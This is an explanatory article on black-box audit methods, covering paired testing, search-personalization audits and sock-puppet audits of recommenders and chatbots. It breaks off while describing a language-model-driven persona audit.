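# Auditing deployed language models from the outside with the methods of search and recommender audits

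## What black-box audits are and what a deployed language model adds

A black-box audit tests a system using only its inputs and outputs. Researchers have run such audits for more than a decade on search engines and on recommender systems, the software that picks the next video, post or product for a user. They send chosen queries or run accounts that pose as ordinary users, then compare the results. They now audit chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the same way. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that most audits of real platforms rely on black-box access because of legal limits and because the platforms do not cooperate.

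Black-box auditing is older than the web. Its logic comes from tests of landlords and employers, a simpler setting in which several of the difficulties that chatbots raise are easier to see.

### Audit studies in housing and hiring

Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, describes the audit study as a field experiment that researchers use mainly to detect discrimination, because people are tempted to give socially acceptable answers in surveys and interviews. A landlord who turns Black applicants away is unlikely to say so to an interviewer, so the auditor sends the landlord two applicants of different races with matching incomes and housing needs, and compares how the landlord treats them. Turner and James (2015), in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, trace these paired tests to community audits of the 1950s. The first national study followed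 in 1977, when the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas.

*What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) describes the procedure. The researchers choose testers who can pass as typical homeseekers and train them in a common script. They draw a random sample of advertised homes. For each home they pair two testers and assign them incomes and household details that make both equally qualified. The testers contact the agent separately, in most studies in random order, and each then writes down what happened without talking to the other. The two testers differ in race, and each race is a *condition*. In an audit of a chatbot, the conditions might be a declared age of 25 and a declared age of 55.

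In the national study of 2012, White renters received better treatment than their equally qualified Black partners in 28.4 percent of tests, and the Black renters received better treatment in 19.6 percent. Some of these differences are due to luck, such as when another customer takes the apartment between the two visits or the agent is in a hurry. Researchers therefore report both a gross measure, here 28.4 percent, and a net measure, here 28.4 − 19.6 = 8.8 percentage points. The gross measure overstates discrimination because it includes differences due to luck. The net measure understates it if some agents favor minority renters, because it subtracts those cases.

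For the national study of 2000, researchers in two metropolitan areas sent three testers, two of them of the same race, to estimate how much of the difference in treatment was due to chance. Race cannot explain a difference in treatment between those two. Turner and James report that, on this evidence, most, if not all, of the cases in which minority testers were treated better appeared random. Online auditors later applied the same idea with the *control account*, which duplicates another account in the experiment and runs at the same time. The difference between identical accounts, or between identical repeated queries, is the *noise floor*, and an effect must exceed it to be meaningful.

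Training cannot make two human testers differ only in race, and testers may also know what the study is looking for and act accordingly. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided both problems by using fictitious resumes instead of people. They sent nearly 5,000 resumes in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago and assigned the names at random. Applicants with White-sounding names needed to send about 10 resumes to get one callback, while applicants with African-American-sounding names needed to send about 15. Because the same resume went out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other, only the name can explain the gap.

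Strictly, that is an effect of names, which may also hint at social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this by comparing the names' callback rates with the education of mothers who had given their children those names, and found little relationship. The concern still applies to other audits, including those of chatbots, where an auditor can often signal who the user is only through text.

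### Five designs for auditing a platform

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed using audit studies to examine internet platforms. Their opening example is SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines ran for travel agents, which listed American's own flights first, often ahead of shorter and cheaper ones. The company's president told Congress that this preferential display was the reason for building the system. Travel agents and competitors had noticed the pattern on their screens. One person making a few searches would not notice subtler patterns, especially on platforms that show each user something different. The paper describes five ways of looking for such patterns systematically, which differ a good deal in what they can establish about causes.

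In a *code audit*, the researcher obtains the program's code. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would reveal the cause of a program's behavior, even if the company agreed to it. A large ranking program has no line of code instructing it to discriminate, and its behavior depends on the data it processes. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed publicly about what it did, and some resorted to feeding it inputs and watching the outputs. The objection is stronger for language models, whose behavior comes from billions of learned numbers and hardly at all from rules that a programmer wrote.

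A *noninvasive user audit* collects what real users already see, through surveys or search results they agree to share. It can show that one group gets worse results but not why, because the auditor doesn't assign users to groups. Users who differ in income, for example, also differ in where they live, what they search for and what they have clicked before. Survey answers also contain errors because users misremember what they saw.

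A *scraping audit* sends repeated requests to the platform and records the replies. A journalist at The Atlantic used one to count the 76,897 micro-genres into which Netflix sorted its films. Sandvig and colleagues thought scraping audits had the same causal weakness as user audits, since the researcher manipulates nothing. This is true of a scrape that only gathers pages, but an auditor who sends two queries that differ in a single word, many times each, can attribute a gap between the replies to that word. A *repeated-query audit* (or query-only audit) sends chosen queries many times in this way and compares the outputs, without building up user histories. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, define algorithm audits in general almost the same way, as repeated querying and observation of the output.

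The *sock-puppet audit* most closely resembles the housing test. A sock puppet is an account or simulated user that the auditor controls and presents to the system as an ordinary user. Each one follows a *persona*, a fixed description of traits and behavior, so that two puppets can be alike in everything except the trait under study. Random assignment then supports a causal conclusion, as it did with the resumes. Auditors can also use sock puppets to study subjects that real users would hesitate to share, such as HIV status or poverty. However, the auditor feeds false data into a live system and may run into legal trouble for it. A puppet is also at best a proxy for a real person's experience, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) states.

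The last design, the *crowdsourced audit*, replaces the programs with paid or volunteer testers who carry out set tasks. Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising of the five, largely because American computer-crime law seemed less likely to apply to a person using a website than to a program doing the same. The design supports causal claims as well as a sock-puppet audit does if the researchers assign roles and tasks to the testers at random. When testers search from their own homes and accounts, the effect of the trait being studied is hard to separate from the effects of everything else about them.

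Search was the most common subject of the early audits. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms, of which 25 examined search, 12 advertising and 8 recommendation.

### One company instead of many landlords

The housing audits of the 1970s measured how common discrimination was. The researchers were less interested in any single landlord than in the whole market, so they chose advertisements at random to represent it. Their *estimand*, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, was the rate of discrimination across many landlords.

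An audit of a search engine has a different estimand, because the auditor studies one named company. Sandvig and colleagues point out that Google's share of searches reached 98 percent in some countries, so a survey of all search engines would have little point there. Covering many platforms is also harder, because each has its own sign-up process and page layout and requires separate software. Sandvig and colleagues compared the work to investigative reporting or a prosecutor's inquiry, and expected the companies to fight back.

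Turner and James draw a similar distinction in housing between research tests, which use representative samples, and enforcement tests, which document how one provider treated particular people to support a lawsuit. In recent national studies, contracts with the housing department barred the use of results on individual providers as evidence in court. An algorithm audit combines the single target of an enforcement test with the large sample of a research test.

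The contrast reflects habit more than principle. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* reports on more than 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 large companies, enough to compare the companies with one another. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact from an employer by 2.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation between companies of 1.9 points. The gap was therefore 4.0 points at a company one standard deviation above the average and 0.2 points at a company one below.

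An auditor studying a single system has no landlords to draw at random, so the auditor samples queries, accounts and moments in time. With ten thousand queries to one chatbot, an auditor can measure its behavior on those questions in that week very precisely, but learns nothing about its competitors and probably not much about how it will behave next month. Metaxa and colleagues stress that platforms change their algorithms constantly and often without telling anyone. *Drift* means a change in a deployed system's behavior over time, announced or not.

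### From a message to an answer

When a user types a question about pension plans into a chatbot's window, several stages come between the question and the answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists them layer by layer.

The company's servers first check the account's subscription, its settings, and perhaps the experimental group the company has assigned it to, and may use these to choose which version of the model gets the question. The software then places the question in a longer text, which can include hidden instructions from the company (the *system prompt*), standing instructions from the user, notes the chatbot has kept from earlier conversations, and everything said so far in the current one. Two people who type the same sentence may therefore send the model quite different inputs. Earlier questions can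 also affect later answers, an effect called *carry-over*. Auditors guard against it by switching memory off and opening a new chat for each query.

The next part is the language model, which *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes as a system that predicts the next token in a sequence. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model gives every possible next token a probability. The software picks one, usually by a draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 as the opening word and "No" has 0.4, about four answers in ten will open with "No", and the rest of each of those answers will build on that word. Along the way, the system may run a web search and add the results to the text from which the model continues.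 Filters may also block or alter the answer before the window displays it.

The *model* is the trained network, and the *deployed system* is the product built on it, including its hidden instructions, filters, search, memory and routing. An outsider can reach the model by two routes, called *access surfaces*. The *chat interface* is the website or app that ordinary users see. The *API*, or application programming interface, lets a developer's program send text to the model and get text back, with the developer's own instructions and without tools unless the developer asks for them. The choice of route affects the result. When Wang and colleagues asked seven systems identical questions by both routes, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. Outsiders also cannot confirm that both routes use the same version of the model.

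Harvey and colleagues adopt a distinction between model audits, which examine the language model itself, and application audits, which examine the product. Their test of Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, was an application audit and required only the ability to send it questions. Auditors still have little settled practice to follow. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs (2025)*, which applies sock-puppet tests to chatbots in the context of elections, notes that there are no established methods for independently measuring chatbot moderation.

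An auditor who applies the methods of search and recommender audits to a deployed language model meets three differences. First, the same question can get different answers. Wang and colleagues graded each reply from the chat interfaces as right or wrong, and two runs of the same question still disagreed about one time in twenty. The text of the replies can vary far more than these grades. Second, answers depend on wording, so an auditor who means to change only the user's background may change the answer through an accident of phrasing. Harvey and colleagues found that Rufus gave worse answers to questions in minoritized dialects of English, and that typing errors widened the gap. Third, there is usually no ranked list. An auditor can compare two pages of search results link by link and position by position, but cannot compare two paragraphs of advice about pensions that way. The auditor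 therefore needs a *grader*, the person or model that turns a free-text answer into a score or category.

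## How repeated-query audits of search engines separate personalization from noise

Search engines often return different results for the same query. Part of the difference is personalization, where the company tailors results to the user. The rest is noise, which would appear even between two identical users. An auditor has to work out how much is due to each.

Many later search audits built on the procedure in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017). The first version, from 2013, covered only Google, and the 2017 version added Bing and DuckDuckGo, which promises not to personalize. The researchers ran their experiments in fall 2012 and spring 2013, so the results apply to the search engines of that time.

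### One feature at a time

Hannák and colleagues tested which facts about a user change search results. For each feature, they created one account per value, alike in every other respect, plus a control account that duplicated one of them. Google offered three choices of gender at sign-up, so the gender experiment needed four accounts: one male, one female, one "other" and a second female as the control. Every account sent the same 120 queries once a day for 30 days, and a script saved the first page of results each time, which produced 14,400 pages for gender on Google alone.

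Suppose an audit runs the same query from a female control account, an identical second female account, and a male account that differs only in gender. The difference between the two female accounts' results is the noise floor. The difference between the male account's results and the control's includes the same kind of noise plus any effect of gender, so only the part above the noise floor is evidence that gender affects the results.

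The accounts also had to look real. The researchers ran them in PhantomJS, a browser that a script can control and that handles cookies like an ordinary browser. They gave each account its own name and picture and opened its welcome emails. By default, each account's user was a 27-year-old woman using Chrome on Windows 7. As far as the researchers could tell, neither Google nor Microsoft banned or flagged any of them.

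### Comparing two pages of results

The *Jaccard index* measures how far two pages contain the same results. It divides the number of results that appear on both pages by the number that appear on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index, J, is 1 if two pages have the same results and 0 if they have none in common. Two pages of ten results that share nine contain eleven different results between them, so J = 9/11, or about 0.82. The index ignores the order of the results.

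*Kendall's tau* measures order. For every pair of results, the auditor checks whether both pages put the same one first. If C pairs agree, D pairs disagree and each page has the same n results, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Ten results form 45 pairs. If two neighboring results trade places, 44 pairs keep their order and one reverses, so Kendall's τ is (44 − 1)/45, or about 0.96. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

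The 2013 paper used *edit distance* instead of tau. This is the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn one list into the other. For example, turning "c, b" into "a, b, c" takes two steps, a swap and an insertion. The 2017 version reports average taus of 2.12 for Google and 1.94 for Bing in the location experiment, but tau cannot exceed 1. The change of measure seems to have caused the mistake, since 2.12 is the edit distance from the 2013 paper, where it means about two changes per page.

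Tau has two further weaknesses for search. It needs both lists to contain the same items, and it treats a swap between ranks 1 and 2 like a swap between ranks 9 and 10, although users mostly click near the top. For these reasons Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, used *rank-biased overlap*. For each depth d, it takes the share of the first d results that the two lists have in common, A(d), and then forms a weighted average:

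RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A(d)

The auditor chooses p between 0 and 1, and a smaller p gives more weight to the top ranks. Robertson and colleagues set p at 0.938 so that the first 13 ranks carried 80.4 percent of the weight, matching those ranks' share of clicks.

### Removing noise before measuring it

A duplicate account measures noise but doesn't reduce it, and high noise can hide a small effect. Hannák and colleagues therefore removed what noise they could. They sent every query through the ordinary web page, because search APIs sometimes return different results from the page users see.

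All accounts sent each query at the same moment because search companies constantly update the index, the stored catalog of web pages that results come from. On both Google and Bing, the Jaccard similarity between one day's results and the next day's was about 0.9, and the effect of location on Google was about the same size. An auditor who searched from Massachusetts on Monday and from California on Tuesday could have mistaken a day's changes in the index for an effect of location.

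Search engines run on many data centers, which can hold slightly different copies of the index. The researchers sent all accounts' queries to the same network address so that differences between data centers could not affect the comparison.

Search engines also use the network address of a computer to guess its user's location, so all accounts used addresses from a single block of 256, except when the researchers were studying the effect of location. When the researchers rented 22 machines in an Amazon data center in Virginia, nine of them unexpectedly received Google results with links to British websites. All nine had addresses in the same larger block. The researchers suspected that Google's location database wrongly placed that block in the United Kingdom, and they stopped using Amazon's machines to collect search results.

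Carry-over, the influence of one search on the next, required a separate experiment. The researchers had noticed that a search for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, returned results about Hawaii if the same browser had just searched for "hawaii". To find out how long this influence lasted, they searched for "test" in one browser, waited, and then searched for "touring", while a second browser searched only for "touring". With waits of less than ten minutes, the two "touring" pages shared seven of their ten results on average, and the browser that had searched for "test" also received pages about the Turing test. Two lists of ten that share seven results contain 13 different results, so their Jaccard index is 7/13, or about 0.54. The differences the researchers later found between locations were all much smaller.

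The influence of one query on the next disappeared after ten minutes, and other pairs of queries gave similar results, so the researchers waited 11 minutes between queries. At that pace, 120 queries take 22 hours, so each account could run the list only once a day. Bing and DuckDuckGo showed no carry-over, but the researchers kept the same interval for all three search engines.

Some noise remains after these precautions. Search companies run A/B tests, altering the results for some users to see whether those users click more, and an outsider can neither see these tests nor turn them off. The control account measures the noise that the other precautions miss. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021) describes the same precaution in an audit of Amazon's shop, where each control account had a "twin".

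### Subtracting the noise floor

Accounts that researchers create have short histories, so they cannot show how much personalization real users get. To measure this, Hannák and colleagues recruited 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them $2 each. Each participant's browser ran 80 searches through a server that the researchers controlled. As each query passed through, the server sent the same query from two fresh accounts.

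Each search produced three pages, one from the participant and two from the controls. At each rank, the researchers counted how often the participant's result differed from a control's, and how often the two controls differed from each other. If, to use invented numbers, the participant's result at rank 5 differed from a control's in 30 percent of searches and the controls differed from each other in 16 percent, personalization would account for 30 − 16 = 14 percentage points at that rank. The measured difference, averaged over all ranks, was 11.7 points on Google and 15.8 on Bing, and it was statistically significant at every rank (p < 0.0001).

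The subtraction slightly understates the effect, because noise and personalization sometimes change the same result. Suppose that noise makes a result differ with probability n and personalization makes it differ with probability s, independently of each other. The results then match only if neither has changed them, so they differ with probability

1 − (1 − n)(1 − s) = n + s − ns

Subtracting n leaves s(1 − n). If noise changed 10 percent of results, personalization that changed 13 percent would show up as 11.7 points.

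A more specific problem with the Google figure is that it compares results from two versions of the search page. Participants used the unencrypted page because the encrypted one rejected requests that came through the researchers' server, while the controls used the encrypted page. The 2013 paper calls 11.7 percent a lower bound because Google turned off some kinds of personalization on unencrypted pages. But the two pages also differed for reasons unrelated to the user. In a week-long trial with browsers that had no history, two browsers that both used the encrypted page had an average Jaccard index of 0.998 and a tau of 0.88. When one browser used each page, the values were 0.95 and 0.79.

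In the trial, noise affected the order of the results more than encryption did. It lowered tau by 0.12, and the switch to the unencrypted page lowered it by a further 0.09. But the switch had more effect on which results appeared, lowering the Jaccard index by 0.048, compared with 0.002 for noise. Hannák and colleagues' conclusion that noise mattered more than encryption therefore holds only for the order, and some of the 11.7 points may come from the mismatch between the pages. The two errors work in opposite directions, so we can't be sure that the figure is a lower bound without knowing their sizes.

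Other auditors have left out the duplicate. In *You can't see what you can't see*, Lai and Luczak-Roesch (2019) had 30 public officials in New Zealand search on their work computers, and ran the same searches at the same time on a fresh virtual machine and through an anonymous browser. They concluded that personalization may hide up to 20 percent of relevant information. But no two of their setups were identical, so their figure includes an unknown amount of noise.

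Robertson and colleagues also had no duplicate, but they used a better comparison. They installed a browser extension for 187 participants that ran each search in two windows at once, one ordinary and one incognito, without the user's cookies. The difference between the two windows' results was 19.3 percent larger for participants logged in to Google than for those who were not. Noise inflates the difference measured within each group, but because it affects both groups, it probably cannot explain the gap between them.

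### Which features changed the results

In the experiments with created accounts, only two features had an effect above the noise floor, and one of them was being logged in. On Google, logged-in accounts received the same results as accounts with cleared cookies, but in a different order. On Bing, cookies changed both the results and their order.

Location also affected the results. Hannák and colleagues sent queries from ten US states and found an average Jaccard index between locations of 0.91 on Google and 0.87 on Bing. DuckDuckGo's results were essentially the same everywhere. On pages of exactly ten results, one replaced result would give an index of 0.82, so Google's average is closer to one replaced result on every second page, although they describe it as a difference of about one result per page.

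The user's browser, operating system, age and gender made no measurable difference. Neither did the user's history, which surprised the researchers because Google had publicly said that it used search history. To test history, they gave accounts the habits of 20 demographic groups, based on data about the websites each group visits. For example, an account representing people who earn over $150,000 ran 100 searches typical of that group each day before sending the 120 test queries. In a simpler version, each account searched for news 24 times a day and always clicked on links to one assigned website, such as Fox News. After 30 days, that website ranked no higher for the account than for a control account that never clicked.

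The few features that mattered do not readily explain why real users saw so much personalization. Hannák and colleagues read through the most personalized Google results and found that most of the differences concerned location. People who searched for a chain store saw branches in different places, even though all participants' searches reached Google from the same network address. Google may have known from their accounts where they lived, which a newly created account would not reveal. The researchers accept that their method can show that a feature matters but not that personalization is absent, since they tested a limited set of features and queries.

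A more recent audit did find an effect of browsing history. In *Digital Gatekeeping*, Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025) used bots in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York to search for topics in the Israel-Palestine conflict and for neutral topics such as home workouts. Some of the bots had first visited 20 news pages. Results differed more among bots with a browsing history, but the effect was significant only on Google. The bots had no Google accounts, and Google says it does not use browsing history in that case. The two audits' findings needn't conflict, since the audits were more than ten years apart and covered different topics. Damião and colleagues also found that location had a larger effect on queries about the conflict than on neutral ones.

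### What the subtraction assumes

The subtraction works well only if identical accounts receive nearly identical results, because the remainder, s(1 − n), shrinks as noise grows. If personalization changes 13 percent of results (s), the remainder is 11.7 points when the noise floor (n) is 10 percent, but only 2.6 points when it is 80 percent. Chatbot answers would easily exceed 80 percent noise if an auditor compared them word for word.

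Even in search, the amount of noise depends on the query. In *Location, Location, Location*, Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues (2015) kept the same controls, gave Google exact coordinates for each search, and sent every query twice from each place. For local queries such as "school" or "airport", two identical searches often returned quite different pages. About a quarter of this noise came from Google Maps results, which sometimes appeared on only one of the two pages. After subtracting the noise, the researchers found that 18 to 34 percent of local results varied with location. For politicians and controversial topics, the differences between places were so close to the noise floor that the researchers hesitated to call them personalization. A single noise floor for all 240 queries would have been too low for the local ones and too high for the rest.

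The amount of noise also varies between search engines. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2020), in *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19*, divided 200 identical automated browsers among six search engines and had them search for "coronavirus" at the same moment. Google's top ten results were consistent across browsers, while DuckDuckGo's and Yandex's varied. Each engine had 32 or 33 browsers. Comparing every pair of 32 browsers gives 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 comparisons per query, while one account and its duplicate give only one. With 496 comparisons, an auditor can measure the spread of the noise as well as its average.

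A page of search results is a short list, so a program can compare two pages by checking whether their links match. No one has to judge what the links mean, but the comparison ignores content. Hannák and colleagues note that they counted a.com and b.com as different even if both pages contained the same information. By 2017, the lists had become less uniform. Robertson and colleagues found 14 types of result on Google's pages, and 65.5 percent of the boxes that answer a question directly had no link that the researchers could extract and compare.

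Limited personalization also made the comparison easier, because most users saw mostly the same links. By contrast, *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports a case study in which AI agents cited sources that matched the user's preferences or political party, and concludes that agents are closer to personalized social media than to traditional search engines.

Finally, the auditors knew what people searched for. Hannák and colleagues took 110 of their queries from Google's list of popular searches in 2011 and the other ten from popular health topics on WebMD, so any effect they found would reach many people. But a list with more gadget queries would have shown more personalization on average, because on Google 88 percent of results for "what is" queries were identical across accounts, compared with 66 percent for queries about gadgets.

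On some topics, an auditor doesn't have to choose which queries to run. For *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025), researchers searched for the names of all 5,883 candidates in the 2023 Swiss federal elections. Search queries are also short (2.2 words on average in the audit by Robertson and colleagues), so an auditor's wording will often be exactly what real users type. A request to a chatbot can be several sentences long, and two people who want the same thing will rarely phrase it the same way.

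## How sock-puppet accounts measure recommender systems

An auditor can send a search engine the same query from two accounts and compare the results. YouTube's homepage and TikTok's For You feed need no query and choose videos based largely on the account's watch history. Many of the videos in that history came from earlier recommendations.

Suppose a new user watches one cooking video. The next page offers more of them, the user picks one, and within a week the feed is mostly recipes. Both the user's taste and the recommender produced this history, and a list of the videos watched does not show how much each contributed. Search auditors try to remove carry-over, the effect of earlier activity on later results, but recommender auditors want to measure it, so they need accounts whose whole history is known.

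An audit cannot test every possible viewing history. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, counted at least 40 recommendations for each video, so a user who follows ten in a row can take 40^10 different paths, or about ten quadrillion. Each path needs its own account, because watching a video changes the later recommendations and an account cannot go back to try another path. Chandio and colleagues followed five paths from each starting video.

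### From a new account to a comparison

In a sock-puppet audit of a recommender, the auditor creates accounts, trains them on chosen content, records what the platform recommends, and compares the recommendations with a baseline. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) repeated this cycle every week for 27 weeks in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.

Each week the researchers created 21 TikTok accounts with common American names and ages between 22 and 24. Every account had its own phone, with its GPS position and network address set to New York, Texas or Georgia. At the end of the week, they erased the phones so that nothing would carry over to the next accounts.

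During one day of training, Democratic and Republican accounts watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported their party. The researchers matched the two parties' channels by followers and likes, but 8 of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. If TikTok's recommender responds to that difference, part of any gap between the accounts is due to channel type rather than party.

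For the next six days, each account watched up to 1,200 videos from the For You feed, which produced 284,093 recommendations in all. Three language models classified the videos' political stance from transcripts by majority vote, but only about a quarter of the recommendations had transcripts.

The baseline was a set of neutral accounts that skipped the training. An auditor can also compare accounts with opposite training, or run identical accounts to measure how much recommendations differ by chance. Ibrahim and colleagues found that Republican accounts received about 11.5 percent more content favoring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more content favoring the other side than Republican accounts did, most of it attacks on Democrats. Only 323 of the 567 runs succeeded, and the neutral accounts ran only in Georgia because more phones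 would have raised the risk of detection.

Chandio and colleagues trained accounts on 32 fringe or 32 mainstream YouTube videos, then recorded each account's recommendations starting from either a fringe or a mainstream "seed" video. The seed affected the recommendations much more than the training did. An auditor who trains accounts at length and then starts them all from the same video may therefore underestimate the effect of their histories.

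### A hundred thousand trained accounts on YouTube

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) tested whether YouTube leads partisan users to more partisan and more extreme videos. The researchers trained 100,000 sock puppets, each on 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right. The puppets watched each video for 30 seconds, so each had a watch history of 50 minutes. The researchers then saved each puppet's homepage and had it start from a seed video and follow the top "up next" recommendation up to 20 times.

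To place a video on a political scale, they looked at the Twitter users who had shared it and counted how many well-known figures on the left (L) and right (R) those users followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the users who shared a video followed 5 figures on the left and 15 on the right, its slant is (15 − 5)/20, or +0.5. The scale runs from −1 to +1, and the researchers labeled videos at +0.6 or above "very right".

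The homepage recommendations matched the puppets' training. The first recommendation was a very-left video for 58.0 percent of very-left puppets and a very-right video for 65.5 percent of very-right puppets. Across the first eight recommendations, the figures fell to 33.6 and 48.0 percent. Along the trail, the share of very-right videos grew by 37 percent for very-right puppets, with no comparable growth for very-left puppets.

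The evidence that the videos became more extreme is much weaker. Between the start and end of the trail, the average slant of matching videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left puppets and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right ones. With this many puppets, even such small shifts are statistically significant, but Haroon and colleagues considered them too small to matter much. The 2022 preprint by Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, had described recommendations to "increasingly radical content" on the basis of shifts of 0.06 and 0.05. Both versions used the same number of puppets and videos watched, so the conclusion changed more because of how the researchers measured and judged the shifts than because of new evidence.

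Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These made up 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 percent at the tenth, and 36.1 percent of puppets received at least one. The last figure is much higher than the others but largely follows from them. If each of 20 recommendations has an independent 2 percent chance of being from such a channel, the chance of receiving at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent.

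Haroon and colleagues concluded that the audit suggests a right-wing bias in YouTube's algorithm. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion the same year in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), using six personas from far left to far right. Chandio and colleagues argue that such contradictions come partly from differences in method, and their result about seed videos shows how easily this can happen.

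### Separating the user's choices from the recommender's

Haroon and colleagues' puppets always accepted the next recommendation, so the audit shows what would happen to a user who did the same, but not whether that user would have watched videos that were less partisan without the recommender. Someone who watches far-right videos may have gone looking for them.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) added this comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They drew 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the browsing records of 87,988 people in the United States, choosing only people with centrist or far-right news habits. For each history, four bots with their own accounts watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four.

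The control bot then watched the 60 videos that the real person had watched next, while the other three bots followed fixed rules. One always watched the top "up next" video, one watched a random video from the first 30 in the sidebar, and one watched a random video from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers called these three "counterfactual bots" because they show what the person would have watched by following recommendations alone.

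Every video received a partisan score based on its channel, with 0 in the middle and positive scores on the right. The researchers then subtracted:

user preference = score of the control bot's videos − score of a rule-following bot's videos

Suppose that a person's own videos average 0.20 and the "up next" bot's videos average 0.12 (both numbers are invented). An ordinary sock-puppet audit would measure only the 0.12 and might conclude that YouTube pushes this user to the right, while a study of the person's browsing would measure only the 0.20. Comparing the two shows that the person's own choices were 0.08 further right than the recommendations. If the bot had averaged 0.25 instead, the recommender would have been pushing the user to the right.

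Over 1,304 runs, the rule-following bots watched videos that were less partisan than those the control bots watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Before adjusting for the news in each person's history, a regression estimated the gap in partisan score at 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the random sidebar choice and 0.047 for the random homepage choice. Partisan scores across videos had a standard deviation of 0.08. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the "up next" gap by about 0.003, so 20 of them would widen it by about 0.06.

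However, the design compares a person choosing with recommendations available to a bot choosing from recommendations alone. The subtraction does not isolate a preference free of YouTube's influence, because the real people may have found many of their videos through recommendations, and the control bots replayed those videos too. The comparison is enough to reject the idea that following YouTube's recommendations in 2023 would have made these viewers' videos more partisan on average. It provides little evidence about the years before 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm, or about how the viewers acquired their tastes.

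The findings of the two YouTube audits agree more than their conclusions do. Haroon and colleagues found that recommendations leaned toward the puppet's political side, but less strongly than the training videos. When the training videos differed by 1.0 in slant, the first homepage recommendation differed by only 0.58. A recommender can therefore favor videos that match a user's politics and still offer a milder mix than the user would choose.

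In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how long a viewing history affects recommendations. Bots copied a far-right viewer's history for 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 centrist videos, whether the bot had started with 30 or 120 far-right ones. On the homepage, a few still appeared after 90 centrist videos, and they declined more slowly for bots with the longer far-right history. Auditors can therefore get different results for the same account depending on whether they measure the sidebar or the homepage.

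The researchers used accounts because, in their tests, recommendations related differently to the watch history when a browser was logged out. Haroon and colleagues had relied on cookies because creating 100,000 accounts was not feasible, and Chandio and colleagues' tests supported cookies as an easier substitute. The disagreement matters most for long histories, because a browser that restarts during days of viewing may lose its cookies and therefore its training.

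### The same behavior with different visible traits

An auditor may also want to know whether a platform treats people differently based on who they appear to be. Suppose one puppet declares an age of 25 and watches what young people watch, while another declares an age of 55 and watches what older people watch. If their feeds differ, either the declared age or the viewing history could be the cause.

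In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues define an estimand that separates the two. Let S be a trait that the platform can see or infer, such as age. Let π be the account's policy, the rule by which it decides how to respond to each post. Let Y be the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed. The effect of changing the trait from s₀ to s₁ is then

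Δπ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

E is the average over all histories that could result. Both terms use the same policy π, so only the visible trait can explain the difference. Comparing the two puppets above would put π₁ in the first term and π₀ in the second, which would mix the effect of age with the effect of behavior.

Accounts that follow the same fixed policy can still make different clicks. If the platform shows different posts to the account that declares an age of 55, that account will like different posts, which will change what it sees next. The estimand rightly includes these later effects because a real user would experience them too.

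To hold the policy fixed, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, run the accounts. They wrote 14 personas based on US Census data and a Pew Research Center classification of political views. For every post, the model received the persona and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post. Each persona had 80 accounts (1,120 in total), which the researchers randomly divided into four groups of 20. One group displayed the persona's own traits, and each of the others changed one trait: age through the declared birth date, gender through the display name, or location through the network address.

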